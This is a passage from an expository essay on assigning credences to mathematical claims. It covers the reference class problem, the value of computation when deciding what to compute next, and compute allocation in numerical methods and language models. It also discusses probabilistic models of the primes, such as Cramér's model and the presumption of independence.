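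Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is the main objection to attaching credences to methods. The license plate number belongs to three classes with different proportions of primes. Among numbers of about its size, 6 percent are prime. Among those that also pass the three divisibility checks, about 22 percent are. Among multiples of 271 greater than 271 itself, none are. All of these proportions are accurate, but the bettor needs a single probability for this number.

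Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability, including the subjectivist one, has versions that face this difficulty. He calls the versions that seem to escape it "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why probabilities should guide decisions. If he is right, the objection doesn't favor a rival account of mathematical credences, but the bettor still has to choose a class.

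The time limit helps with that choice. A bettor should use every feature they can recognize in time, but someone who can't divide by 271 in their head can't use the class of multiples of 271. Optimal estimators do this automatically. Kosoy and Appel prove that, with enough advice, an estimator that is optimal for a whole class stays optimal on any part of it that an efficient program can pick out, though the allowance for error grows as the part gets rarer. Aaronson similarly asks whether a person knows a fast algorithm for some family of questions and recognizes that the given question belongs to it.

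But sometimes no efficient program can determine which of two classes a problem came from. Suppose this is true of two collections of formulas, and 70 percent of the formulas in the first are satisfiable but only 30 percent in the second. The same formula then gets credence 0.7 as a member of the first collection and 0.3 as a member of the second. To settle on one credence, the reasoner needs information about the formula's origin or a prior over the two collections. MacFie accepts that choosing a class is somewhat subjective, and compares this to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a single string can have almost any probability depending on the choice of universal machine.

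Another reply gives up on finding the probability of an individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish that problem from the problem of making many such predictions at once. With many predictions, one can check the cases on which two predictors disagree. Suppose one predictor gives credence 0.8 to each of a thousand formulas and another gives 0.5, and 600 of the formulas turn out to be satisfiable. Lowering the first predictor's credences by 0.2 reduces its average penalty on those formulas by 0.04. Penalties can't fall below zero, so a limited number of such corrections will remove large disagreements over large groups. Roth and Tolbert think that statistical methods can efficiently minimize the reference class problem in this way, but can't solve it for an individual case.

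Famous conjectures are mostly individual cases. Kurt Gödel thought one could estimate the probability that, for each *n*, some digit of π between the *n*th and the *n*²th is not zero. He said this probability approaches 1 as people check larger and larger *n*. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask at which *n* the probability would pass 0.999. MacFie notes that a program can always contain the truth value of such a claim, even if we put the claim in a standard class. Boolos's question therefore has no answer until someone specifies a class of conjectures and a general method for assigning credences to them.

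## The view that credences matter for choosing what to compute next

Rational metareasoning addresses Savage's complaint about the effort of thinking by treating a computation as an action, worth carrying out if it is likely to improve a later decision enough to justify the resources it uses. Credences about the result therefore matter before the computation is run, because they determine whether it is worth running.

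I. J. Good and J. E. Matheson proposed this independently in 1968. Good proposed it as a way to control search in a chess program. Eric Horvitz and others took up the idea in the 1980s, and Russell and Wefald used it in an Othello program. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts this history and states the problem as a sequence of decisions about whether to compute more or act.

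### What a computation is worth

Suppose a ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if a remote digit of π is odd. A bettor who has credence 0.5 in "odd" and doesn't compute the digit should buy the ticket, for an expected gain of 0.20. If the bettor computed the digit first, they would buy the ticket only when it wins, gaining 0.70 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.35 on average. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 0.15, and computing it makes sense only if it costs less than that.

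The 0.15 comes from avoiding a loss of 0.30 half the time. A bettor with credence 0.9 in "odd" would expect to avoid that loss only one time in ten, so knowing the digit would be worth 0.03. At credence 0 or 1, knowing the digit would be worth nothing. A logically omniscient reasoner has credence 0 or 1 in every mathematical claim and so never has a reason to compute anything. A theory of when to compute therefore has to allow credences between 0 and 1.

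*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's general definition of the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from running a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

How much there is to gain from refining a numerical estimate depends largely on the width of its error bar. Suppose an option has an estimated value of −1, with a normal error bar of standard deviation 2, and the alternative is a sure 0. Based on the estimate alone, the better choice is the sure 0. But there is about a 31 percent chance that an exact answer would show the option to be better, and the average gain from having that answer is about 0.40. The gain would be only 0.08 if the standard deviation were 1, and 1.15 if it were 4. A method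 that returned −1 without an error bar would give no basis for deciding whether to refine the estimate.

The value of a computation also depends on the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Option C has a known value, and checking A or B reduces the payoff by 0.2. If C is worth 0, it is better to check A first, because A might be worth more than B's average of 1, while learning that B is worth only 0.25 wouldn't change the choice. If C is worth 0.9, it is better to check B first, because the reasoner can switch to C if B turns out to be worth 0.25. Only C's value differs between the two cases, so no score based on each option's own uncertainty could give the right order in both.

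### Stopping too early

Planning a whole sequence of computations is usually too hard, so Russell and Wefald proposed a one-step approximation. The reasoner assumes that it will run at most one more computation before acting. The value of that computation is then

E[value of the best option afterwards] − value of the best option now − cost.

Looking only one step ahead works badly when a computation is useful only in combination with others. Suppose it takes ten steps to compute the digit of π, each step subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, and the first nine reveal nothing about the answer. The first step has a value of −0.01, so a one-step reasoner never starts, even though the whole calculation is worth 0.15 before subtracting 0.10 for the ten steps.

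The same thing can happen when every step is informative. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one move in a game wins half the time, and a second move's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. A program can simulate the second move to learn more. A win adds 1 to the payoff, and each simulation subtracts 0.005. One simulated win raises the second move's estimated chance of winning to 5/9, and one loss lowers it to 4/9. In either case, the opposite result on the next simulation would only return the estimate to 1/2, which gives no reason to change moves. The one-step reasoner therefore stops after one simulation, with an average payoff of 0.523. The best policy continues until wins and losses differ by two. It runs 3.6 simulations on average and has an average payoff of 0.532.

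Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the best policy also computes, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility each computation uses up. If perfect information is worth 0.15 and each computation uses up 0.01, the average is at most 15. A particular run can still go on much longer, since simulated wins and losses could alternate for any length of time.

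A reasoner does not always need to look further ahead. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues treated a model's repeated revision of its own answer as a stopping problem and derived a stopping threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain.

Even rough estimates of the value of information helped early game programs. In 2012, Hay and colleagues used them to choose which first moves to simulate in Go on a small board. With 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64 percent of games against the standard search method of the time.

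### Dividing steps among several estimates

Many calculations add up several estimates, so a reasoner with limited computing time has to decide which to refine. Under the Wiener prior, the standard deviation of the trapezoid rule's error is proportional to 1/n. Suppose that estimate *i* has an independent error with standard deviation aᵢ/nᵢ after nᵢ steps, and that each step takes time cᵢ. The variance of the total is the sum of the terms aᵢ²/nᵢ². For a fixed total computing time, this variance is smallest when a little more time on any estimate would reduce it by the same amount. The reduction per unit of time is 2aᵢ²/(cᵢnᵢ³), so nᵢ must be proportional to (aᵢ²/cᵢ)^(1/3).

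With two estimates, a = 8 and a = 1, and steps that take equal compute, the steps should be in the ratio 4 to 1. Ten steps then divide into 8 and 2, and the total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. An equal split gives 2.6. Nine steps on the first estimate and one on the second give 1.79, because a second step on the second estimate would have cut its variance from 1 to 0.25.

*Probabilistic Integration* (2015) lists this kind of control among the benefits that proponents claim for probabilistic numerics. A user can find which parts of a long calculation contribute most to the error and direct computing resources to them. The claim is plausible when the parts have very different errors. If a were the same for both estimates, the best split would be equal, and the error bars would not have affected the choice.

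### Evaluation points chosen in advance

For a single integral, the simplest probabilistic methods make limited use of their credences in choosing where to evaluate the integrand. As *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* (2015) points out, a Gaussian process's error bars don't depend on the observed values when the prior's parameters are fixed, so surprising values never change the choice of later points. Hennig and colleagues report that the best points for the linear-spline prior form a regular grid.

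Even the stopping point can be fixed beforehand. Under a Wiener prior with scale 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the integral falls below 0.01 when there are 29 equal gaps between evaluation points, whatever the function. A classical error bound could also be used to fix a stopping point, without reference to credences.

Planning all the points together still has an advantage over choosing them one at a time. *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026) describes the case of two evaluations under the Wiener prior, where the function is known only to start at 0. A one-step method puts its first point at 2/3 and its second at 1/3, while a method that plans for both puts the first at 4/5 and the second at 2/5. On its own, 4/5 is a worse point than 2/3, but after both evaluations the variance of the integral is 1/75 with the planned points and 1/54 with the one-step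 method.

Observed values affect the choice of what to compute next when the software uses them to fit the prior's parameters, or when the prior includes a constraint such as positivity. *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (Kanagawa and Hennig, 2019) discusses methods that model a positive integrand as, for example, a small constant plus half the square of a Gaussian process g. A small error in g then produces an error about g times as large in the integrand. If g is estimated at 2 in one place and 0.5 in another, with equal variance, the integrand's variance is about 16 times larger in the first place. The method therefore favors regions where it has already found large values.

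Several theorems address when such adaptation can help. Kanagawa and Hennig cite a result that it cannot improve the choice of points for an integral if the class of possible functions is symmetric (−f is possible whenever f is) and convex (any average of two possible functions is also possible). The class of positive functions is not symmetric, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) gives a related result for a wider group of linear problems, where adaptation can reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of two. Both results concern methods without randomness. Heinrich (2024), in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem*, proved that adaptation can improve randomized methods for some mean-computation problems by a factor of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

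Mahsereci and Karvonen also compared fixed and active choices in 100,000 experimental runs. They combined five Gaussian process priors with five ways of choosing points, and tested each combination on 50 smooth functions with up to 30 evaluations and 50 rough functions with up to 50. The active method started with a few random points, then chose each new point by the one-step rule, refitting the prior as it went. On smooth functions, a classical set of points fixed in advance had the smallest errors and the active method came second. On rough functions, the choice of points made almost no difference when the prior had the right smoothness. Calibration depended mainly on the prior, and priors that were too smooth for the function led to overconfidence. At least for one-dimensional integrals like these, choosing a good prior mattered more than how the next point was chosen.

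### The cost of deciding what to compute

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the resulting regress, in which choosing computations optimally is a heavy task that would need a further reasoner to control it, and so on. Halpern and Pass's model leaves out the computation needed to make this choice.

A practical reply is that the controlling rule only has to take little time compared with the computations it controls. Hay and colleagues analyze a choice between a sure 0.5 and an option whose chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 of them, so a table needs only 276 entries, one for each possible record of successes and failures. The time spent on such a table hardly matters if a simulation takes an hour,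 and anyone who faces the same choice again can reuse it. It may be better to skip the table and simulate more if each simulation takes only a microsecond.

One can also learn the rule from examples. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method for language models. For each training question, the method finds the amount of computation that maximizes accuracy minus a fixed weight times the computation used. A small network then learns to predict this amount from features that take little computation to obtain.

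In these replies, the agent stops the regress by using some rule without first calculating whether it is worth using. Russell and his colleagues defended this with the idea of bounded optimality, which evaluates whole programs instead of single computations. A program is boundedly optimal if it does best overall among the programs in some limited set, such as those that can run on a given machine, so it may follow a crude rule for choosing computations. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that this moves the decision from the agent to its designer, and that designing such programs is generally hard.

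### Learning from promises

Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask how an agent could learn to decide well over a long series of problems. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. As with Savage's bet, under standard decision theory the agent should compute the digit first, but nobody can compute this one, and most people would take the 0.6.

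In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then learns the reward of that option only. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. Their criterion requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, by following the hypothesis's recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of promises in these tests grows without limit.

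Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a sure amount xₜ or the value of the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly xₜ. Following it always earns the promised amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, taking the digit earns 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of xₜ and 0.5 on average. To do so, it must take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure amount when xₜ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

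Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(ni²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. A hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the average loss from bad advice shrinks too.

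Unlike a logical inductor, this agent doesn't need a credence for every sentence. It needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion for all hypotheses within a time limit while staying within that limit itself. Their theory therefore doesn't let a reasoner manage every computation it could have run.

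The criterion handles a problem that logically omniscient agents cannot. In this problem, an agent can take either 1/2 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice, and would then always prefer the option it didn't choose. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 1/2, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent tries it.

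The guarantees hold only in the limit, as with logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues say that people cannot learn from any theory at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their criterion also limits the hypotheses' running time but does not count the time used as a loss, so an agent cannot use the criterion alone to decide when to stop thinking.

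### Experiments on dividing computation

Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, measured how much a better division of computing time can improve the results of three neural networks. The networks solve the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, by generating many tours and keeping the best. Bae compared giving every problem 100 samples with the best possible division of the same total, and measured how much longer the tours were than near-optimal ones.

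On problems like those the networks had trained on, the best division reduced this excess by at most 2.5 percent. When half the problems had unfamiliar, clustered cities, it reduced the excess by 13.3 and 11.8 percent for two networks. The third network handled clustered cities almost as well as ordinary ones, and its gain was only 0.5 percent. The variation in difficulty between problems, rather than their average difficulty, predicted the gain. This matches the formula for dividing steps, which gives an equal split when the estimates are equally bad.

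A realistic method can't know the best division in advance. Bae tested one that takes 20 samples on each problem, fits a curve to predict the benefit of more, and divides the rest accordingly. For the two networks with large gains, it achieved 88 to 93 percent of the possible improvement, even counting the initial samples. For the third, it made the results worse by 1.35 percentage points, more than the best division could have gained. The regress had a measurable effect here, because the computation used to find out where to compute outweighed the benefit of the information. A simple procedure for improving finished tours also reduced the excess about ten times as much as reallocation did, and after it reallocation could gain almost nothing.

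A similar choice arises with language models, which can generate more text or more attempts before answering. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that gives a question extra attempts according to how much a model's sampled answers disagree. Across five open-weight models and five reasoning tasks, the method was more accurate on average than splitting the same budget equally among questions. Most of the improvement came at small budgets of about four to eight attempts per question.

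In these experiments an outside procedure divided the budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can divide it themselves. Seven reasoning models took mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions, visible point values and a single limit on reasoning length shared across the questions. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. The study measured how much reasoning they used on each question.

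A model can evidently be good at mathematics without being good at choosing which problems to work on. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and put less effort into later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.17 in the shortest exams and −0.48 in the longest. The correlations between points and effort were only 0.00 and 0.11. In 20-question exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on just 40 percent of the questions on average. Instructions to plan ahead spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it toward valuable questions.

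This weakness may depend on how the models are set up. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit stage in which an agent reasons about what work to do next. Across three frontier models and four benchmarks, this agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets. These results support treating the choice of computations as a separate task, but the agent also used more of its budget, so better choices may not explain all of the improvement.

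None of these results directly shows how much another minute of thinking is worth on a particular question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes to measure this by randomly assigning different reasoning budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same question. The difference in success rates between budgets would give the expected improvement, which one could compare with the extra computation required.

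### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Dividing a fixed budget doesn't always require calibrated credences. In the example with a = 8 and a = 1, multiplying both error bars by ten leaves the best division at 8 and 2 steps. In Bae's problem, it is optimal to give each new sample to the problem where it reduces the expected excess most, so it is enough to rank these reductions correctly at every stage. Knowing only which estimate is worse isn't enough, because in the first example that is also consistent with a division of 9 and 1 steps.

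Deciding when to stop is different, because it compares the expected benefit of further computation with the time or money it takes. For the integral of x² from 0 to 1, the trapezoid rule's error falls below 0.01 with five gaps. A reasoner who trusts the Wiener prior's standard deviation would continue to 29, almost six times as many as necessary. Overconfidence makes a reasoner stop too early. Suppose the bettor has credence 0.9 in "odd" on tickets that cost 0.30, but only half of the digits turn out to be odd. The bettor values knowing each digit at 0.03 when it is worth 0.15, and so wrongly refuses to pay 0.10 to compute it.

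A ranking can also fail when computations use different amounts of compute, even with a fixed budget. Mahsereci and Karvonen point out that two scores can agree on the best evaluation point but disagree once each is divided by the compute used. Suppose one evaluation uses 1 unit of compute and removes half the variance of an integral, and another uses 2 units and removes 90 percent. The second removes more variance and gives more information, measured as half the logarithm of the old variance over the new. Per unit of compute, however, the first removes more variance (0.50 against 0.45), while the second gives more information (0.58 against 0.35). The reasoner has to know which of these matters for the decision.

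Noise also tends to inflate estimates of the gain from reallocation when the same noisy data determine both the division and its estimated benefit. In one of Bae's tests, the estimated gain was 2.2 to 2.6 percent, while the true gain was 1.1 to 1.6 percent. The chosen division might still be reasonable, but the estimate would have misled someone deciding whether reallocation was worth the effort.

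Even with calibrated credences, a person choosing what to compute next needs to estimate how much a given amount of work would change each credence. For example, a person might have credence 0.5 that the thousandth digit of π is odd, and the same credence for the 10¹⁰⁰th, and be well calibrated over digits of both kinds. A computer can settle the first question in a fraction of a second, but no known method can settle the second.

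## Why smooth functions suggest priors and discrete facts resist them

Most successful error bars so far have been for integrals, linear systems and differential equations, but Savage's bettor wants a credence about a digit. People disagree about whether success with integrals carries over to digits, primes and theorems. The usual reason for doubt is that knowing a smooth function's value at one point helps predict its values nearby, while knowing one digit of π doesn't seem to help predict the next.

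### What smoothness supplies

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 never has a slope steeper than 1, and a computer evaluates it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1. Every other point is within 0.05 of one of these eleven, so every unknown value is within 0.05 of a known one. The trapezoid rule's error for the integral is then at most 0.025. The slope limit and eleven evaluations restrict the function's value at every point before anyone has chosen a prior, so the prior only has to assign probabilities to the functions that remain possible.

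Linearity also helps, because an integral is in effect a weighted sum of function values, and a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal. A Gaussian process over the function therefore gives a normal distribution for the integral with no further assumption, and each update takes only linear algebra. Hennig and colleagues point out that numerical methods mostly work by turning an intractable problem into a series of linear ones, so Gaussian distributions unsurprisingly keep appearing when those methods are reinterpreted in probabilistic terms.

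Satisfiability has neither advantage. The four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" can't all be satisfied, because each excludes a different one of the four possible assignments. If we delete the last "not", setting both variables to true satisfies every clause. Trying assignments doesn't help much either. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them, so a computer that tries a billion without success has excluded only about one in 10²¹.

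But the proportion of assignments that satisfy a formula behaves much like an integral. A clause with three different variables excludes exactly one assignment in eight, so swapping one such clause for another changes the proportion by at most 1/8. A thousand random assignments are usually enough to estimate the proportion to within three percentage points. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is hard because it requires determining whether the proportion is exactly zero.

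### Smooth functions that contain hard problems

Smooth functions can contain questions of this kind too. In 1982 Ker-I Ko and Harvey Friedman studied functions that a computer can evaluate to *n* binary digits in time polynomial in *n*. *Parameterized Uniform Complexity in Numerics* (Kawamura, Müller and colleagues, 2012) describes how Ko and Friedman built an infinitely differentiable function of this type whose maximum nobody can compute in polynomial time unless P = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and it includes satisfiability.

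The construction gives each formula a number N and each of its assignments a number M below N. The function is zero except for narrow bumps, with one at 1/N + M/(3N³) exactly when assignment M satisfies formula N. Evaluating the function at a point is fast, because the program only has to work out which N and M the point belongs to and check one assignment. Finding the maximum over an interval is harder. The bumps get lower toward 0, so the maximum between 0 and the end of formula N's stretch shows whether any assignment satisfies formula N.

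The integral can be even harder to compute. All the bumps for one formula have the same area, so the integral over its stretch gives the number of satisfying assignments. Such counting problems form the class #P. *Notes on space complexity of integration of computable real functions* (2014) states that integration stays within polynomial time for all infinitely differentiable functions of this type only if every #P problem has a polynomial-time solution.

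Solving a differential equation can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Kawamura, Ota and colleagues (2013) proved this in *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations* for equations whose right-hand side is differentiable once. When the right-hand side has more derivatives, they could prove only hardness for the counting hierarchy, which lies within PSPACE. The table shows how hard the result can be to compute when a polynomial-time program computes the function or the right-hand side.

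| Smoothness | Maximum | Integral | Differential equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable once | NP-hard | #P-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Differentiable *k* times, *k* ≥ 2 | NP-hard | #P-hard | Hard for the counting hierarchy |
| Infinitely differentiable | NP-hard | #P-hard | No hardness result in 2013 |
| Analytic | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

These results show that smoothness alone does not make a problem easy, but they matter less for error bars than they may seem to. The bumps must shrink faster than any power of 1/N to keep the function smooth. If a formula's number has ten binary digits, its bump is about 10⁻²¹ high, and detecting it takes about 70 binary digits of precision. If the number has a hundred binary digits, detecting the bump takes about 6,900, while ordinary computer arithmetic carries 53. Someone who needs the integral to six decimals can ignore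 nearly all of the bumps.

Kawamura, Müller and colleagues call such functions "artificial" and say they clearly do not arise in practical applications. They ask which functions numerical analysts have in mind when they say that integration is easy. One answer is the analytic functions, which are given by a power series near every point. The integrand exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) from the earlier example is analytic. Classes defined by how fast the derivatives may grow lie between the analytic and the merely smooth functions, and the complexity of finding a maximum rises from polynomial time to NP-hard as the allowed growth increases. *Representations and evaluation strategies for feasibly approximable functions* (2017) adds that the theory treats all continuous functions alike, while methods built on polynomials or ratios of polynomials favor functions that are easy to integrate.

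Even analytic functions can be hard to integrate when they have many variables. In the example with slopes of at most 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 11 points in one dimension and about 6 × 10¹⁹ in nineteen. *Multivariate Polynomial Integration and Derivative Are Polynomial Time Inapproximable Unless P=NP* (Fu, 2010) considers products of simple polynomials in many variables and shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of their integrals within any factor, however large. *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* (2008) proves that integrating a polynomial over a many-dimensional triangle is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time if the polynomial depends on a fixed number of variables. A smooth prior will still give an error bar for such an integral, but when only a few evaluations are feasible, that error bar may depend almost entirely on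 the prior.

### Rounding errors

Discrete facts can have good priors, and rounding errors are the most familiar example. Von Neumann and Goldstine's advice to treat them as random often works.

Suppose a bank rounds a million amounts to the nearest cent and adds them up. In the worst case, every amount is off by half a cent in the same direction, and the total is off by $5,000. If the errors behave like independent uniform draws between −0.5 and 0.5 cents, each has a standard deviation of 0.29 cents, and the total has a standard deviation a thousand times that, or $2.89. For a million unrelated amounts, $2.89 is a much better guide to the size of the total error than $5,000.

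But if every amount is a third of a dollar, each rounding loses a third of a cent and the total is $3,333 short. The random model is badly overconfident here because it doesn't account for the pattern in the amounts.

### Cramér's model of the primes

The primes are the best-studied case. In 1936 Harald Cramér imagined a series of urns containing black and white balls, where the chance of drawing a white ball from urn *n* is 1/ln *n*, the average density of primes near *n* given by the prime number theorem. *The distribution of maximal prime gaps in Cramer's probabilistic model of primes* (2014) quotes his proposal to study the primes by analogy with the numbers of the urns that yield white balls.

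The model gives each number between 10,000 and 10,100 a probability of about 0.109 of being prime, so it predicts 10.9 primes with a standard deviation of 3.1. The actual count is 11. The prediction takes a few seconds and doesn't require testing any of the numbers for primality.

Such predictions can help plan a computation. *An algorithm and computation to verify Legendre's Conjecture up to 3.33·10¹³* (2024) uses the model to analyze a search for a prime between each pair of consecutive squares. Near 10²⁰, about one number in 46 is prime. If the numbers behave independently, the chance that 636 of them are all composite is about one in a million, so a program will rarely have to test that many before it finds a prime.

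*The distribution of prime numbers* points out an obvious flaw in the model. The model gives a positive probability to *n* and *n* + 1 both being prime, but one of them is always even, so this never happens after 2 and 3. Such errors might average out over a long enough interval. Near x = 10¹⁰⁰, an interval of length (ln x)³ contains about 12.2 million numbers. The model predicts about 53,000 primes in it, with a standard deviation of 230, which is less than half a percent of that count.

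In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the errors do not always average out. In intervals near *x* whose length is ln *x* raised to any fixed power greater than 1, the number of primes infinitely often exceeds the model's prediction, and infinitely often falls short of it, by at least some fixed percentage. The model predicts that for powers above 2 such deviations eventually stop.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. A prime above 5 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so dividing it by 30 leaves a remainder of 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. Five of these eight remainders fall in the thirteen numbers from 7 to 19, which would contain about 3.5 of them if they were spread evenly. So the thirteen numbers starting 7 above a multiple of 30 contain, on average, 44 percent more primes than Cramér's model predicts. Maier replaced 30 with the product of many more primes and showed that the unevenness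 persists over much longer intervals than mathematicians had expected.

*Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) also attributes the failure to Cramér's random numbers being spread evenly over all remainders. It discusses improved random models that take remainders into account, and these show the same deviations Maier found in the primes.

Cramér's count is correct for much longer intervals if the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) states that, under this condition, the count holds for intervals from X to X + X^(1/2+ε), for any fixed ε above 0. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 in a form that a computer can check. If that proof is correct, the prior that Cramér guessed in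 1936 is provably accurate for these intervals, though provably wrong for much shorter ones.

### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to turn this way of reasoning into a general theory. They start from the rule, mentioned earlier, of multiplying the probabilities of two claims until someone shows a connection between them.

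They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. If *x* and *x* + 2 are independently prime with probability 1/ln *x*, there should be about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, and the probability of four or more under this model is about 3 percent.

Part of the discrepancy has a known explanation. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 would be (2/3)² = 4/9, but the true proportion is 1/3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The correction for 5 is 15/16, and the corrections for all primes together multiply the estimate by about 1.32. Adding up the chances for all numbers below 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs without the corrections and 440,368 with them. The actual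 number is 440,312.

A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. In this example, someone who notices only that both numbers are odd multiplies the estimate by 2, which is further from 1.32 than the original factor of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not require each new argument to improve the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons for being unsure of such an estimate. One is chance, since a short interval may happen to contain unusually many twin primes. The other is that someone may find an argument that changes the estimate completely. For example, the presumption of independence gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many prime pairs *x* and *x* + 1, until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even. They acknowledge that their probabilities cover only chance. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to bet on those probabilities,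 because the largest errors come from arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

The rule also applies outside number theory. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin tosses, the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Christiano and colleagues also reviewed a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. From a random sample, they estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model supports about 30 percent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because without a formal standard it is hard to know how often one could find an equally convincing argument for something false.

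A formal standard would be a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns an estimate. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no program that has them all. Even simple rules can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, nobody can prove anything else about them, and a program always guesses the midpoint of the proven range. It then assigns probability 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations of A and B, for a total of 2.

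### Estimates without sampling

Later work has tried to make such reasoning compete with random sampling on well-defined problems. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of neural networks with random weights over normally distributed inputs. In their main example, this average is an integral over 256 dimensions. Their method calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the network's internal values layer by layer, and drops the terms that are too small to matter.

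For a network of width *n*, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations for a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only n/ε² for fixed depth, small enough ε and polynomial activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). In tests at width 256 it beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The method uses the network's weights, so it avoids the objection that numerical methods ignore known source code. But the theorem concerns the average error over random networks and does not provide a credence for any particular network.

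The same approach works for some discrete problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a way to estimate how many assignments satisfy a random formula with three variables per clause, with roughly the same accuracy as sampling. For the permanent, a sum over all ways to choose one entry from each row and column of a matrix, the estimates are still worse than sampling. The methods generally succeed where the problem has enough symmetry.

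A good estimate of an average can still be a bad guide to a yes-or-no question. Random formulas with 100 variables and 500 three-literal clauses have about 13 satisfying assignments on average, since each of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)⁵⁰⁰. Yet most of these formulas have none, because satisfying assignments tend to come in groups, and a few formulas with enormous numbers of them raise the average. If the assignments were independent, nearly every formula would have at least one.

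### Learning from values and learning from arguments

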